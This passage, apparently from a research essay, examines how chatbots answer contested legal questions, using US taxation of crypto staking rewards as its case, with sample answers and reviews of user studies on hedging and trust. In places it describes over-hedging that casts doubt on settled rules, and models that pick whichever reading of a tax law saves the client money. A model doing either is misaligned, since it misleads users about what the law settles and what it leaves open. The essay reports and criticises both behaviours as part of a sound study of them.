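A real dispute may make no difference to the person asking. Suppose a user received coins worth $100 in March and sold them for $140 in October of the same year. Under the IRS's reading, the user has $100 of income and a $40 gain. Under the rival reading, the user has a $140 gain. The United States generally taxes gains on property held for a year or less at the same rates as wages, so the user owes about the same either way. The chatbot should therefore work out the result under each reading before deciding whether to bring up the dispute.

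Another worry is that people can't use what they learn. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pub-LawBench* that most tests of legal AI suit professionals, while the public needs direct answers it can act on. In their example, a tenant's heater has been broken for weeks, the landlord ignores the problem, and the tenant asks whether it's all right to stop paying rent. A professional might want to hear about "constructive eviction" and the relevant section of the California Civil Code, but a survey of the case law would only get in the tenant's way. The answer they recommend for the tenant is to send a written notice with a seven-day deadline and pay the rent into an escrow account held by a third party instead of withholding it.

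That advice is good partly because the tenant will have the money ready if a court later decides that the rent was due. The deadline and the use of escrow vary by state, so the chatbot should also ask where the tenant lives. People who can't judge the merits of a dispute can still respond sensibly to it, as long as somebody tells them what happens if each side wins. A staking user can pay the tax and claim a refund later, as the Jarretts did. Where a step like this exists, it may be the most useful part of the answer.

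A chatbot can say which reading of the law is stronger even though it has no authority to settle the question. Tax lawyers have no such authority either, and clients pay them for that judgment. But because the chatbot lacks authority, it should not present its choice as settled law. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why this matters more for language models than for people: a vast number of users put their questions to the same system, they often treat its polished answer as final, and there is no counterpart to the procedures for appealing a court's interpretation or contesting an official one. A lawyer's bad choice harms fewer people, and they know whom to complain to.

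A chatbot should report a rival reading only when real authority supports it and accepting it would change what this user owes, does or risks. When it reports one, it should say which reading is stronger.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model gives only one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over meanings and justify their choices. They count vagueness as ambiguity and exclude terms that clearly have one correct sense. The label applies to a chatbot that tells someone running their own staking equipment that new coins are simply "income" when they arrive, which is disputed, but not to one that says a gain on a sale is taxable, which nobody competent disputes.

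They describe nine kinds of harm, of which three matter most for advice. One, which they call epistemic narrowing, takes two forms. In the first, the user loses sight of the alternatives. A taxpayer who never hears of the rival reading can't file a refund claim based on it before the deadline. In the second, a borderline case is put into a category as if it clearly belonged there. Their example is the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, whose yes-or-no questions force unusual facts into preset categories. They suggest a user in this position may need "a brief map of the gray zone", meaning an explanation of why the case could go either way.

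Another harm is normative smuggling, in which the model presents a value judgment as a neutral fact and so replaces the user's own judgment. If a chatbot tells a woman of 42 that she "should" have a mammogram every two years, that advice rests on a judgment, already made for her, about how many false alarms are worth one prevented death. The third harm is that the power to decide what contested terms mean shifts from people who answer to the public to the companies that build and deploy the models. If millions of taxpayers file according to one chatbot's reading of a vague rule, the company behind it will have done much to set the practice, though no legislature or court gave it that job.

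Other harms on the list matter less for tax advice. For instance, Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a museum chatbot may deprive visitors of the chance to work out for themselves what a painting means. Few people want to interpret the word "income" on their own, so a chatbot can do it for them without harm. The paper is also conceptual and illustrates these harms without measuring how often they occur.

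It also concedes that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful at all, and that ambiguity collapse is a concern only when it leads to one of the harms. For the user who sold every coin in the year it arrived, choosing the IRS's reading without comment seems harmless.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues blame several pressures for the collapse of competing readings into one. Training tends to reward a single confident interpretation and penalize hedging. Companies deploy models as classifiers that must return a label. Chat windows invite one question and one answer. Short prompts leave gaps that the model fills from patterns in its training text.

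A benchmark can add to this pressure without anyone intending it. One *Pub-LawBench* measure uses a model to extract the key points from a reference answer, then calculates what share of them appears in the answer being tested. Suppose the reference contains five points, all supporting one reading. An answer that includes all five points scores 100%, whether or not it mentions the rival reading. An answer that includes only three, because it uses the remaining space to explain the rival reading, scores 60%. Training a model to do well on this measure would teach it to leave out disputes unless the reference answers included them. Another measure rewards a higher density of legal terms, which is odd in a test meant for the public.

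The paper's remedies include treating a list of plausible readings as good behavior in training, and adding controls that let users switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". These controls would help people who suspect a dispute. But someone who thinks the tax rule is clear has no reason to choose "show me alternatives", so the default answer still has to mention the dispute.

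### Four other ways to answer

One alternative is to commit to the best-supported reading and grade its strength, as in "report the coins when they arrive; the IRS would probably win if you challenged this." This answer is short, the user can act on it, and it suits people who have to make decisions on expert advice. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that they need explicit statements of how confident the experts are, as well as evidence of how far to trust those statements. It reports that intelligence analysts and climate scientists have resisted being so explicit. If the grade is vague, people can agree on the wording while meaning very different odds. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and when the analyst Sherman Kent asked the people who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had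 in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Probably" also doesn't tell the user what the other reading is or what it would change, so this format works best when little is at stake.

A conditional answer, such as "if you used a platform, then this; if you used your own equipment, then that," works well when facts are missing, because users can check their own records to see which branch applies. It works less well when the rule is contested, because a user who reads "if the coins count as new property, you owe nothing yet" can't check whether they do. The conditional is still worth giving if the system also states how likely each branch is and what to do in the meantime.

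Asking the user for a fact has the same limit, since no reply can settle a disagreement among experts. But the reply can show that the disagreement doesn't matter in the user's case. For example, if the user says the coins came from a platform, most of the remaining doubt about staking disappears.

The last option is to send the user to a professional. This makes sense when a lot of money or a person's health is at stake, but not for someone like Oliver, whose disputed deduction was worth $180 at most. A referral also works better when the user has a specific question to bring. A user who asks an accountant "Does *Paschall* apply to me if I ran my own equipment?" will get more for the fee than one who asks about crypto in general.

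### What legal experts preferred

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) gave a similar choice of formats to 20 legal experts, most of them practicing attorneys. In workshops in August 2023, each expert looked through 20 realistic questions drawn from a set of 33, picked two to four, and said how a chatbot should respond. The seven strategies on offer ranged from a bare content warning to a recommended action, with refusal, legal information, and help with the question or the possible outcomes in between. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose to recommend an action. Most votes went to the strategies in between, and the experts preferred giving information to making judgments.

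Many of the experts liked having a chatbot ask follow-up questions, because lawyers spend much of a first meeting finding out what happened. Some objected that the chatbot would collect sensitive details without the confidentiality that protects a talk with a lawyer. The experts agreed only partly on how a chatbot should respond, and those who used AI more were more open to tailored answers.

Participants suggested that, to separate information from opinion, a chatbot may state the law but should not apply it to the user's case, recommend a step, predict who would win or weigh pros and cons. For example, it may say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but not that falling asleep drunk in a parked car could count as drunk driving. The distinction matters in the United States because states forbid unlicensed people to give legal advice, though it isn't always obvious what courts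 will count as advice. Cheong and colleagues cite a 1960s Connecticut case in which a booklet about trusts and taxes did count.

On a contested question, these rules would exclude much of what the user needs. A ban on predictions would stop the chatbot from saying that the IRS is likely to win. Keeping to "information" doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because someone has to choose what to include. A chatbot that quoted just the staking ruling would be giving only information, but it would still hide the dispute. The better lesson from the workshops is probably that a chatbot can report a good deal, including who has ruled, on what facts, and who disagrees, without giving an opinion on the user's own case.

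The study is limited because its experts judged answers modeled on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some of their caution reflected errors common at the time. Cheong and colleagues also didn't consult the people who would be asking the questions. Lawyers may underestimate how often those people would get no opinion without a chatbot.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version asks them to give the strongest arguments for each significant view and to allocate attention based on how widely accepted and well supported each one is. Where no valid opposing view exists, a model should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". It should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does.

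OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty: limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear user intentions, things nobody can know, and predictions. The list omits expert disagreement about what a rule means. A staking dispute could be classed as a prediction about how a court will rule, but a model that followed the list literally might respond "my information may be out of date" when the reason for doubt is that lawyers disagree.

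The document also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the answer has a probability *p* of being right. A confident answer then scores 4*p* on average, and a hedged one scores 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so the confident answer does better whenever *p* is above 50%. If a confident wrong answer scores −8 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 90%. OpenAI gives no scores, and it asks for more caution when mistakes would be serious. But a developer who spaced the scores evenly would be training a chatbot to state the IRS's reading without hedging whenever that reading was even slightly more likely than not to win.

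On legal, medical and financial questions, OpenAI wants models to inform users, add a short disclaimer, and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. A disclaimer alone is not enough. If a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, OpenAI considers it a violation to say only that the model isn't a licensed adviser and that the choice depends on the user's goals. The approved answer gives some general guidance and offers to make the case for and against the stock.

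OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec is partly a target and that current models don't fully match it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a later update on August 18 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives similar guidance. It asks for balanced information on contested questions, warns against false balance, and asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even if that conflicts with an official body's position. For staking, this means that the IRS's view deserves as much weight as its legal authority and reasoning justify, but doesn't settle the question just because the IRS is the tax agency.

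### Three answers about staking

Suppose a user in the United States asks in late 2026 whether tax on staking rewards is due when the coins arrive or when they are sold, and says nothing about how the coins were staked. One possible answer collapses the dispute:

> You owe tax on staking rewards when you receive them. Their market value on the day you gained control of them counts as income. When you sell them, you'll have a gain or loss based on that value.

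This answer summarizes the IRS's position accurately, briefly and clearly. For someone who used a platform, it is also close to the best available forecast. But the words "you owe" present an agency's interpretation as settled law. Someone who earned $40,000 in coins on their own equipment would pay the tax without learning that the Jarretts are suing to recover tax paid in similar circumstances, or that the time to claim a refund is running out.

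A second answer over-hedges:

> The tax treatment of cryptocurrency is complex and still changing. Staking rewards may be taxable when you receive them, when you sell them, or both, depending on your circumstances. Selling coins may also have tax consequences. Experts disagree on some of these issues, so it's best to consult a qualified tax professional.

None of this is false, so a rater who looks only for errors might prefer it to the first answer. But saying that a sale "may" have tax consequences is over-hedging, because a gain on a sale is taxable. The answer also uses "may" for the part that experts dispute, so the user can't tell which part is disputed. "Depending on your circumstances" suggests that a missing fact would resolve all the uncertainty. The answer mentions that experts disagree, but it doesn't identify any of them, give their arguments or say which view is likely to prevail.

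A third answer separates the parts:

> It's settled that you owe tax on any gain when you sell the coins. It's disputed whether you also owe tax when you receive them, but the IRS has the stronger case. In Revenue Ruling 2023-14, the IRS treats rewards as income at their market value once you are free to sell or transfer them. The US Tax Court ruled for the IRS in June 2026 in *Paschall v. Commissioner*, a case about a staking platform customer. The opposing view is that the coins are new property, like a farmer's crop, and aren't taxed until you sell them. Joshua and Jessica Jarrett are arguing this in a federal court in Tennessee, over coins from Joshua's own equipment, and the judge had not ruled as of early September. If you used a platform, I expect the opposing view to lose. If you ran your own equipment, it has a better chance, but the IRS is still more likely to win. If you report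 the coins as income now and the IRS turns out to be wrong, you can claim a refund, generally within three years of filing. If you wait until you sell and the IRS turns out to be right, you'll owe the tax with interest and perhaps a 20% penalty, though disclosing your position on the return can reduce the risk of a penalty. Did you use a platform or your own equipment, and roughly how much were the coins worth?

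The settled part comes first because it applies to everyone and shows that the doubt doesn't extend to the sale. Naming the ruling and the cases lets the user, or an accountant, check them. The answer also includes a detail that affects each authority's weight, for example that the Tax Court's case involved a platform.

The answer ranks the readings in words, without a percentage. OpenAI asks its models to do this by default, and that seems right here too, because nobody has the data to tell a 65% chance from a 75% one. The phrase "more likely to win" makes clear that the estimate is about what a court will do. Readers can also see the reason for the ranking, since only the IRS has a ruling and a court decision supporting its reading.

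The paragraph on consequences is the part most users can act on. Someone with $10,000 of rewards who pays tax at 24% can pay $2,400 now and perhaps get it back, or keep the money and risk owing it later with interest and up to $480 in penalties. The answer leaves that choice to the user, who knows better than the chatbot whether $2,400 would be hard to pay this year.

Clarifying questions come at the end, so that a user who never replies still has an answer to use. OpenAI recommends this order for most requests. The chatbot attempts an answer, then says what further information would improve it. If a wrong assumption could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, the chatbot should ask first.

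This answer is about six times as long as the one that gives only one reading, and it would be far too long for a question about $30 of coins. Two sentences would do: "Report the coins as income once you can sell them. Some people who run their own equipment are challenging this in court, but at this amount it hardly matters." Whatever the layout, the AI still has to decide what matters enough to include. Even the long version leaves things out, including the bill in Congress that would let taxpayers defer the income.

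### False balance and the order of readings

An answer can describe two readings accurately and still mislead if it presents a weak one as equal to a strong one. Journalists have long had this problem. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) studied articles about global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first. A chatbot can easily do the same by putting two readings of a law in a two-column table, which makes them look equally strong even when one has much less support.

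OpenAI's rule that attention should match acceptance and support is a reasonable safeguard, but a reading's acceptance can differ from its support. Many people who write about staking have an interest in the outcome, so a chatbot that judged acceptance by counting articles would give the rival reading too much weight. Legal authority is a better guide. Space is also an unreliable way to show a reading's strength, because an unfamiliar argument takes longer to explain. The long answer above gives the two readings about the same amount of space, and this is balanced only because it also states that the IRS has the stronger case.

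Over-hedging and false balance can both come from a habit of mentioning other views. If a developer rewards a model whenever it mentions another view, the model will report more disputes, but it will also invent doubts about settled rules. A test set should therefore include settled questions too, as HealthBench does.

When one reading is clearly stronger, it should usually come first, because some users will read no further. When the readings are close, the order can depend on the user's situation. A user in Ohio who asks whether state betting laws apply to Kalshi's contracts should first hear what the appeals court for Ohio has held, and then that another court disagrees. For mammograms, neither panel outranks the other, so the chatbot might start with what they agree on and then explain how each weighs false alarms. Randomizing the order for each user would keep one side from always benefiting,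 but the order would then no longer show which reading is stronger.

The order of the readings may affect the model as well as the reader. Suttle and Lillis tested models as judges and found that their verdicts sometimes changed when the two sides' arguments swapped places. When a chatbot writes its own answer, what it writes about the first reading also becomes part of the input for the second. Developers could check for this effect by having the model grade the readings in both orders. If the grade changes, the chatbot has no sound basis for calling either reading stronger.

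### When the user wants one reading to win

People who ask about a disputed tax rule usually hope for a particular answer. Someone who writes "Staking isn't taxed until you sell, right?" has shown the chatbot which reading they prefer. Under OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A developer can test this by asking about the same coins on behalf of the taxpayer, a business partner who will share the tax bill, and an ex-spouse who wants the income counted. The chatbot may give each person different advice, but it should rate the IRS's reading as equally strong in all three answers.

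A user's wishes can also push a chatbot toward too strict a reading. A user who is terrified of an audit may want to hear that every doubtful deduction is forbidden, and a chatbot that agreed would lead them to pay tax they don't owe.

A user can still ask for help with one side. OpenAI says its models should generally agree to argue for any position on a spectrum of opinion, and a taxpayer in a dispute with the IRS needs someone to make the best case for the rival reading. The chatbot can write a letter making that case and separately tell the taxpayer that the argument will probably lose. Choi and colleagues found that some models chose whichever reading of an ambiguous tax law saved the client money, as an advocate would. A chatbot should not do this when the user has asked a neutral question.

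OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override, so that a model's position doesn't drift with the tone of the conversation. Those instructions can come from the user or from a company that builds a product on the model. The 2025 document acknowledges that users may not know when a company has overridden the default, and it sets a stricter standard for OpenAI's own ChatGPT. A tax-software company could tell the model to prefer whichever reading produces the bigger refund. Its customers would see confident answers and lower tax bills, but they couldn't tell that the company had chosen the reading.

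## Measuring whether users understand that an answer is contested

Users can miss a dispute even when an answer states it plainly, not only when something is hidden from them, such as an instruction for tax software to favor bigger refunds. Suppose someone earned $10,000 in staking rewards on their own equipment and asks a chatbot when the tax is due. The chatbot replies that the IRS has the stronger case, that a court is still considering the other view, and that anyone who pays now can claim a refund later. The reply's success depends on five outcomes that studies often treat as one.

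| Outcome | What it means for this user | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees that the answer qualifies one of its statements | Ask straight away which statement it qualified |
| Recall | Still remembers the qualification when filing in April | Ask again at least a week later |
| Understanding | Knows that tax experts disagree, not merely that the chatbot may be wrong | Ask why there is doubt, and offer several reasons to choose from |
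| Suitable confidence | Thinks the IRS will probably win but could lose | Ask for the chance that a court would side with the IRS |
| Action | Pays now, discloses the position or sees an accountant | Offer choices with different costs and risks |

A user can reach one of these outcomes without the others. Someone who distrusts all chatbots may see an accountant without noticing the qualification. Someone else may understand the dispute but pay anyway because a possible refund isn't worth the trouble. A study that records only behavior therefore can't show what people understood.

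Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure, either. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026), a review of 58 studies, counted 68 different measures of uncertainty. Some surveys are not in the table, such as the one that accompanied the Indian contract-law audit, which asked students about their checking habits and not about what they had understood.

### How well users judge AI answers

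Most of the evidence concerns confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people each read 40 AI answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants saw the model's explanation but not the probability it had assigned to its answer.

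The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants' confidence scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. An answer to a contested question is longer when it describes two readings instead of one, and the extra detail could make users more confident in the reading the chatbot favors, even though that detail is meant to explain the doubt.

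Participants were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, participants' confidence tracked accuracy more closely. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, and they mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

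Every question in these experiments had a right answer, so confidence was appropriate if it matched how often the model was right. For a contested question, the best available substitute for a right answer is probably a panel of experts who forecast what a court would decide. A user who puts the chance of a particular ruling at 70% when the panel puts it at 75% would count as well informed.

Users also have good reason to ignore many of the hedges they see today, because a hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. The models also rarely acknowledged missing information, and when a question left out what it was about, only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the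 gap.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The results are less clear in the middle of the scale than at the ends. "I'm fairly sure it's" scored 68%, 16 points above "pretty sure", though few people could say how the two differ. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the 16-point gap may come from just four people.

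Averages also hide how much readers differ, as when Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the phrases that the UN's climate panel uses, such as "very likely", on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's.

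A dataset made for AI developers suggests how widely readers differ in interpreting hedges, though it also hides some of that variation. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected 10,000 hedged sentences and had five people rate each one's confidence from 0 to 100. They discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for that level of confidence, which left 12,762 of about 50,000. Some discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as 100 for a refusal to answer. But the filter also removes ratings from readers who sincerely take "probably" to mean something unusual, and a chatbot has to serve those readers too.

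An answer that uses "likely" also has to give the reason for the doubt. Even if everyone read the word the same way, they couldn't tell from it whether lawyers disagree or the chatbot hasn't checked the latest rulings.

### What users do when an AI expresses doubt

The best-known experiment on this is now mostly of historical interest. Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most participants saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For some, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

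| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers shown | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Expressing doubt in the first person significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Expressing it impersonally had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, though the two phrasings didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure.

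Kim and colleagues placed the doubtful phrases at random on right and wrong answers. In the first-person group, participants got 75.7% of the questions right when the AI expressed doubt and 73.6% when it didn't, both well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no expressions of doubt. The phrases therefore seem to have made people more careful in general. That was a good policy with an assistant that was wrong half the time, but it would be a worse one with an assistant whose settled answers are nearly always right.

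The impersonal phrase "It's not clear" is closer to what a chatbot should say about a contested rule, because it attributes the doubt to the topic rather than to the chatbot. But the study mainly measured agreement, accuracy, confidence, trust and the use of sources. None of these measures tested whether users who read the phrase thought that doctors disagreed or that the chatbot was being modest.

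The experiment also showed that people's reports of what they read can be unreliable. Participants said they had used the linked sources on 64% to 72% of questions, but they had clicked a link on only 31% to 35%.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a similar design with 192 participants and found no gain in accuracy from showing a model's uncertainty. It tested a single score for the whole answer, color highlighting on individual words, and a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. Highlighting words raised the rate at which people agreed with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.

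The diagram is the most relevant here because it looks most like a display of competing readings. It lowered participants' confidence in their own answers but also led them to check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web less. Perhaps they felt that the AI had already done the checking for them by listing the objections. The diagram added both arguments and scores, so the study doesn't show which of them had this effect. But we shouldn't assume that people will read the cases after a chatbot sets out both sides of a tax dispute.

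Placing hedges accurately seems to matter a great deal. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attached hedges to all the wrong statements and no others, and users' acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the model chose which statements to hedge, 69% of its hedges were on errors. Acceptance of the errors it hedged fell less, from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of the correct statements it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. The differences with the model's own hedges were not statistically significant, but the drop for correct statements fits the concern that users may reject settled rules if a chatbot casts doubt on them.

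The main evidence on legal advice concerns people's willingness to act on it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in the UK with a total of 288 people. Participants read advice on traffic, planning and property law, some from ChatGPT and some from lawyers, and rated how confident they would feel acting on it on a nine-point scale. When they didn't know who had written the advice, they rated ChatGPT's higher, by 7.23 to 6.74. A second experiment found the same preference, by 7.08 to 6.82. When the first experiment named the source, the difference was small and not significant. In the third, participants could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance.

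In one of the cases, a landlord had told a tenant that a dog was fine and then threatened eviction under a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT replied that the earlier consent could amount to a waiver, listed two statutes and said the outcome would depend on the specifics. The lawyer called the argument hard to make, explained that a recent Supreme Court ruling would defeat it if the lease allowed only written changes, and described the reasoning that might save it otherwise. The lawyer's answer conveys what is in dispute much better, but a question about confidence in acting doesn't measure that, and a reader who grasped the difficulty might well give the answer a lower rating.

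### The closest tests of disagreement

As of 2026, no one seems to have run a trial that includes a disagreement among experts in an AI answer and then checks whether users understood it. A few recent studies come close.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI based on both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. People followed the advice more when they saw that the two conclusions matched, but seeing that they conflicted had no effect.

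The researchers made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions matched, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a conflict. Their mistake was to treat agreement as proof. Lawyers' disagreement about a rule does carry information, so people might respond to it differently. Still, the result suggests that showing two views side by side isn't enough. Mishra and colleagues propose telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability and explaining the conflict itself, instead of presenting a separate case for each side.

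*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) tested comprehension directly. It showed eighteen graduate students an AI system's answer to a reasoning problem, along with a summary of the system's several attempts, some of which had reached a different answer. The students then had to identify where the attempts had diverged, from options that included a point both sides shared and "Nobody disagreed". Scores on the comprehension questions were between 79% and 82% for all three ways of presenting the attempts. This suggests that educated readers can follow a disagreement when someone lays it out, though the sample was small and the disagreement was between attempts by the same AI system.

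Whether people will look at a second view is less certain. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) offered some participants several AI readings of a poem. Those who viewed more than one wrote better interpretations but enjoyed the task less. They may have been more interested to begin with, so the extra readings may not fully explain the better interpretations. Many participants never opened the other readings, which is a further reason not to hide the rival reading of a tax rule behind a "show more" button.

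People also move towards an AI's view on questions that have no right answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI on questions of opinion rose from 50.0% to 65.2% after they read its response. The study also recorded which side participants thought the AI had taken. A trial on contested law should do the same, because a user may think a balanced answer endorses whichever side it presents first.

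### Does admitting a dispute cost trust?

A company might worry that users will leave a chatbot that keeps telling them experts disagree. Research on science communication gives this worry some support. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted the messages by four kinds of uncertainty: a gap in knowledge, a probability or range of error, the general point that all science may change, and disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence.

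The kind of uncertainty made a large difference. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Most of the negative effects came from reports of disagreement, which had no positive effect in any experiment. A later meta-analysis of 43 articles, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), also found that reporting disagreement had a negative effect. The effect was small, at −0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 45th percentile. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared all four kinds of uncertainty in a single experiment with 2,247 Americans and found that they usually made no significant difference.

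In the 2020 review, "negative" covers any drop in readers' belief in the message, in its perceived credibility or in their intention to follow it. If a message says that staking rewards are taxable on receipt and adds that some experts disagree, readers should believe it a little less. The review would count that drop as a harm, even though it is a success for a chatbot meant to give users suitable confidence. Gustafson and Rice excluded studies of whether readers understood the message correctly, so their review can't show how much of the lost belief was justified.

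It also matters whether people lose trust in a claim or in its source. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust in a number separately from trust in its source. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text, for example that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also read that the true figure lay between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, and others that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The vague words lowered trust in the number by about three-quarters of a standard deviation and trust in the report's writers by about a quarter. The range had no significant effect on either. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave people ranges for Covid statistics in a survey of 10,519 and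 found at most a slight loss of trust in the number and none in the source.

This suggests that being specific protects trust, and that "the IRS won in the Tax Court in June, and one case is still pending" might reduce trust less than "the law is unclear". But the experiments dealt with statistics, and nobody has shown that naming courts has the same effect as giving a range.

In a second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and readers' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. Readers had noticed that there was uncertainty but not how much. If people treat disputes the same way, a user might see a lopsided dispute and an even one as equally contested. An answer could then leave a user thinking the sides are balanced even though it says which one is stronger.

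Readers also interpret such openness differently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, between 25% and 49% of participants in several studies took a stated range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

The more serious worry is that doubt about contested questions could spread to settled ones. Rebekah Nagler (2014) found that Americans who had seen more contradictory news about foods such as wine and coffee were more confused about nutrition and more likely to believe that scientists keep changing their minds. Confused people also had weaker intentions to follow undisputed advice, such as eating vegetables. This was a survey, so it can't prove that the news caused the confusion. If it did, a chatbot that reports real disputes could have the same effect, and a test that contained only contested questions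 wouldn't detect it.

*Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* responds to the general worry by arguing that uncertain information need not leave a person uncertain about what to do. A patient in chronic pain who hears that a drug has between a 10% and a 70% chance of helping may be quite sure they want to try it. The staking user may also hear about the dispute and decide at once to pay now and claim a refund if the IRS loses. Some users may find the news unpleasant, but their money is at stake.

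A company may still have an incentive to avoid expressing doubt. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt lowered people's intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal doubt did not lower it. These studies mostly measure trust soon after people read the message. They don't include users who trusted a confident answer and received a penalty notice two years later, who would presumably lose more trust than users who read either kind of hedge.

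### A score that over-hedging can't win

If doubt can spread, a test has to include settled questions and count the doubts that users wrongly form about them. A simple score does this. Show users answers to both kinds of question, explain what "contested" means, and ask whether each answer is contested. Then calculate

*D* = *C* − *S*,

where *C* is the share of contested answers that users call contested and *S* is the share of settled answers that they call contested. The figures below are invented.

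| Chatbot | *C* | *S* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| States one reading as fact every time | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Hedges every answer | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Reports disputes only where they exist | 75% | 15% | 60 points |

The chatbot that hedges everything would score highest, at 90%, on a test made up only of contested questions. It scores zero here because its answers give users no way to tell contested questions from settled ones. The same share of users think the answer is contested on both kinds of question, and the score is the difference between the two shares. A chatbot that never hedges scores zero for the same reason. If a chatbot hedges mostly in the wrong places, its score is negative.

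That reasoning holds only if users know nothing about the subject beforehand, and some will already know, for example, that a gain on a sale is taxable. A control group should therefore judge the same questions without seeing any answers. If this group labels as contested 50% of the contested questions and 35% of the settled ones, it scores 15 points from general knowledge, and the best chatbot in the table has added 45 points to that.

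The score also doesn't show how a chatbot trades one kind of error against the other. Suppose one chatbot has a *C* of 95% and an *S* of 45%, and another has a *C* of 55% and an *S* of 5%. Both score 50 points. But if 900 of every 1,000 questions are settled, users of the first will call 500 answers contested and be right about 95 of them, or 19%. Users of the second will call 100 contested and be right about 55. The second is better for everyday questions, but the first is better where missing a dispute would do serious harm, so a study should report *C* and *S* as well as the difference.

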